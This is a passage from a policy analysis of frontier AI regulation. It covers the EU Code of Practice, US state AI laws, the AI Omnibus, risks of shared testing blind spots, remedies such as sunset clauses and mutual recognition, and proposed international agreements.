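The AI Office can do a good deal without amending the Code. Signatories accept that every measure in the Code should be interpreted in light of the Code's purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk. If a company tested a model only through its public chat window while its own engineers ran the model for days with many more tools, the office could object that the tests missed the real risk, even if the company had followed its testing plan.

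The Code also leaves room for better methods. If a company can show that another approach is at least as safe and more efficient, the Code's introductory principles favour recognising it as an advance that others might adopt. The company must record why it chose the approach. Proving that the approach is at least as safe is difficult because there is no agreed measure of safety for comparing two methods.

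So far the AI Office has relied on interpretation. In February 2026 it set up the Signatory Taskforce to help companies apply the Code coherently, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Establishment of the Signatory Taskforce of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. In July the taskforce discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, under which a company may consider advancing its models' capabilities because a competitor has deployed a potentially unsafe system. If every company had such a clause, one reckless release could lead them all to loosen their frameworks. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the office told companies to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards.

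Interpretation can strengthen the open search for risks, but it can hardly add a fifth risk to the four specified. European officials have also shown little interest in going further. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, called the existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue AI agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Soares that current safeguards were "entirely inadequate". Both could be right, since a sound rule does little if companies' safeguards are poor and nobody enforces it.

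### Why wide adoption slows correction

Ten developers might each have spent $30 million on the tests and paperwork a rule requires, when a better method would cost each of them another $20 million. The $30 million is gone whichever method they use, so only the new spending should affect the decision. That spending totals $200 million, compared with $20 million if only one developer had adopted the old method. Developers that have already paid may also defend a rule they once opposed, because it obliges any newcomer to spend $30 million as well.

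Copies of the rule in other laws add to the delay. If California widened its definition of an incident, the definitions in New York and Illinois would not change. Even if each of the three legislatures independently had a 60% chance of making the correction each year, there would be only a 22% chance that all three had made it after one year, and 59% after two. Until then, a company that wanted the same practice everywhere could follow the widest definition, but no law would require it to report the newly covered incidents to states that had not yet acted.

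A law can avoid this by referring to another jurisdiction's list instead of copying it, as California did when it tied its rule on devices with screens to Europe's RoHS restrictions. The reference keeps the two rules aligned, but California's rule would also have weakened if Europe had removed a metal from its list.

The most serious problem is a shared blind spot. Suppose five developers test for a new danger, and each test has a 20% chance of missing it. They can all use the same test, or each can use a different one that fails independently of the others.

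| | One shared test | Five independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody finds the danger** | 20% | 0.03% |
| **At least one developer misses it** | 20% | 67% |

If developers use independent tests, at least one of them will almost certainly notice the danger. But it is also more likely that at least one developer misses it and releases a dangerous model, which may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Variety therefore helps only if the developers that find a danger tell the others. Tests built by people who read the same research tend to miss the same things, so the real advantage would be smaller than in the table.

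Variety also makes the regulator's job harder. The Code leaves developers much freedom in how they assess biological risks, and GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ so much that the results are hard to compare. The AI Office can't easily tell whether one company's model is safer than another's or was just given an easier test.

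### Weakening at the source

A company may follow a strict law everywhere because doing so is cheaper than keeping two versions. If the strict jurisdiction relaxes its law, the company no longer has that reason, and people in countries that had no say in the change can lose protection. Governments have recently weakened, or tried to weaken, several of the rules discussed so far.

| Rule | Change | Status in December 2026 |
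|---|---|---|
| **California's vehicle standards** | Congress revoked three waivers in 2025 | In effect since June 2025; California and ten other states sued, and related litigation was continuing in September 2026 |
| **AI Act, high-risk uses** | The AI Omnibus postponed duties on uses such as hiring and credit | Enacted; the duties start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026 |
| **GDPR** | The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025 | Apparently still before Parliament and the member states |
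| **State AI laws** | Members of Congress proposed overriding them | Not enacted |

The three waivers had let California require more zero-emission cars and trucks and lower nitrogen oxide emissions from heavy trucks. Congress canceled them using the Congressional Review Act, under which a simple majority in each chamber can cancel an agency's recent rule if the president agrees. The agency may not then issue a substantially similar rule unless a new law allows it. Congress did this even though the Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress, and the Senate parliamentarian had both concluded that the waivers were not rules the Act covers. Shepardson reported that in September 2026 a federal judge blocked an EPA effort to send more of California's vehicle rules to Congress.

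The revocation meant that California and the states that had copied these standards lost them at the same time, because those states may enforce them only while California has a waiver. The state AI laws are less exposed to this, since New York's and Illinois's acts would remain in force if California repealed SB 53. Because the copies are separate, they are slow to correct but also hard to weaken all at once, unless a higher government overrides them.

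The Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a draft from February, argued for amending the AI Act because technical standards were late, national authorities were not ready, and compliance had become more burdensome than expected. These are fair reasons not to punish companies for missing a standard that doesn't exist, but they also mean that a slow standards process can postpone a legal duty. The draft would also have replaced companies' duty to teach staff about AI with a duty on governments to encourage such teaching.

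The Omnibus did not change the dates for frontier models, and it made one part of the Act stricter. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists a new ban, effective in December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Still, the EU passed these amendments in less than a year, after taking more than three years to pass the original Act, so it can evidently amend the law quickly when it wants to ease a burden.

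The proposed GDPR changes would narrow the definition of personal data for organisations that can't identify the person concerned, and make it easier to train AI on personal data without consent. Companies would have to report only breaches likely to pose a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. A company that had promised GDPR protection worldwide could then give all its users less protection without breaking that promise.

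In 2025, the US Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The White House's recommendations of March 2026 and the bipartisan draft from June have not become law. Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse. According to the Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI. This makes a weak national law less likely, though some Democrats may prefer a stronger one that also overrides state laws.

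A rule can also weaken without any change to its wording. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained that enforcement of the AI Act was not at the level he wanted. It also cites a New York Times report that the Commission's leaders had yet to decide whether to tighten regulation, given that doing so might hurt Europe if other countries did not follow. Leaders may find a rule easier to defend at home if they expect other governments to copy it, but they lose that argument when few do.

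### Remedies and what they cost

A law can specify the result and let the company choose the method, so that adopting a better test doesn't require amending the law. The Code partly does this by requiring tests realistic enough to indicate how a model will behave outside testing, without prescribing a particular test. But a regulator can't observe a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so it has to judge an estimate of the risk, which takes more expertise than checking whether a company ran a specific test. An office with a few dozen specialists may therefore prefer to require a specific test.

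The Code's list of specified risks could grow after certain triggering events, such as two serious incidents of the same kind or an alert from independent scientists. Companies might then have six months to write tiers and tests for the new risk. The AI Act already has a similar process for high-risk uses. The Commission must review the list of those uses every year and can change it without a new law (European Commission, 2025), but it has no such power over the Code's four specified risks.

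The EU AI Act's scientific panel, appointed in June 2026, can alert the AI Office to systemic risks. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel's members were still planning their first work in late November. They were discussing evaluation methods, "socio-technical" risks and the four subjects already on the list, and could also suggest others.

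A trigger set off by a false alarm costs money. If risks are only ever added to the list, each addition also leaves fewer staff for each one. The list therefore needs a trigger for removing risks too, although few officials will want to be responsible for declaring a danger over.

If a law expires after five years unless legislators renew it, they have to review it. The June draft in Congress would have protected the states by having its override of their laws expire after three years. An expiry date on a safety duty is risky because opponents can end the duty by blocking renewal, without winning a vote to repeal it. Companies may also put off expensive security work if they expect the duty to lapse. It would be safer to let only the details expire, such as a compute threshold or a list of approved tests, and keep the general duty to assess and reduce risk.

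**Mutual recognition.** California could accept the report that a company sends to the AI Office instead of requiring its own summaries. Several regimes could then coexist without much duplicated work, and companies would have less reason to demand a single national law. However, companies would choose the most lenient regime that the others recognised, and one regulator's mistake would affect all of them. Regulators could avoid much of this with a narrower arrangement, in which a company submits the same test results to all of them and each decides for itself whether the risk is acceptable.

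Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, contrasts the Brussels effect with experimentalist governance, a theory developed by Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin. The theory describes how governments act when they face the same problem, don't know which measures work and have no central rule-setter. Each tries its own approach, watches the others' results and copies what seems useful. Their policies may converge, but only after some have proved effective. Crum argues that this suits AI better than a single early standard because AI's risks are so uncertain, and that the AI Act is open-ended enough for the EU to learn from other countries.

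CSIS similarly describes the American states as test beds for a future federal law. So far the states' approaches have varied less than that role calls for, because New York and Illinois started from California's text. The main experiment still to come is the Illinois audit.

Experimentalism also needs results to compare, and a rule meant to prevent rare catastrophes may produce none for years. If California and the EU both go five years without a disaster, that won't show which rule was better. Governments would have to compare near misses, thefts and failed safeguards instead, which requires defining and counting them in the same way. Variety in methods therefore works best with uniform reporting, but developers increasingly use the same methods while each jurisdiction counts incidents differently.

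### A common rule by agreement

Governments can also negotiate a common rule instead of waiting for one to spread through the market. An agreement can cover countries where following the strictest rule would cost companies more than they would gain from it, including countries whose developers sell little in Europe or the United States.

Finland and Norway have proposed an international body to monitor AI safety. By October 2026, 20 other countries had signed the initiative and the EU had backed it, according to Uuk's newsletter. The Trump administration opposes international regulation, and the president has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax". A monitoring body could collect incident reports from many countries and look for dangers missing from everyone's list, which none of the four regimes does. But the leading American developers would have little obligation to report to it while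 their government stayed out. Canada has separately proposed a Technology Stability Board, which several civil society groups want the EU to support.

The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", a set of commitments on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that the international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). Britain would therefore have no binding frontier-model rule of its own while it negotiated.

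The G20 includes China as well as the United States, so a compact could reach developers that neither the Code nor the state laws now govern. But the G20 works by consensus, which tends to produce vague texts, and even a vague text may not win every member's agreement. Crum notes that China signed the general statement on AI at the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain declined.

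Companies are easier to persuade. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety in November 2026 and promised shutdown mechanisms. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have made such mechanisms compulsory. The French safety group CeSIA objected that the Paris Call lacks a means of enforcement.

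If the G20 did agree on a detailed compact, every later change would need the same consensus. No single government could weaken it the way Congress weakened California's vehicle standards, but any one government could block a correction after a new danger appeared. The Finnish and Norwegian body could publish evidence of the danger without that consensus, if companies or governments had given it the information.
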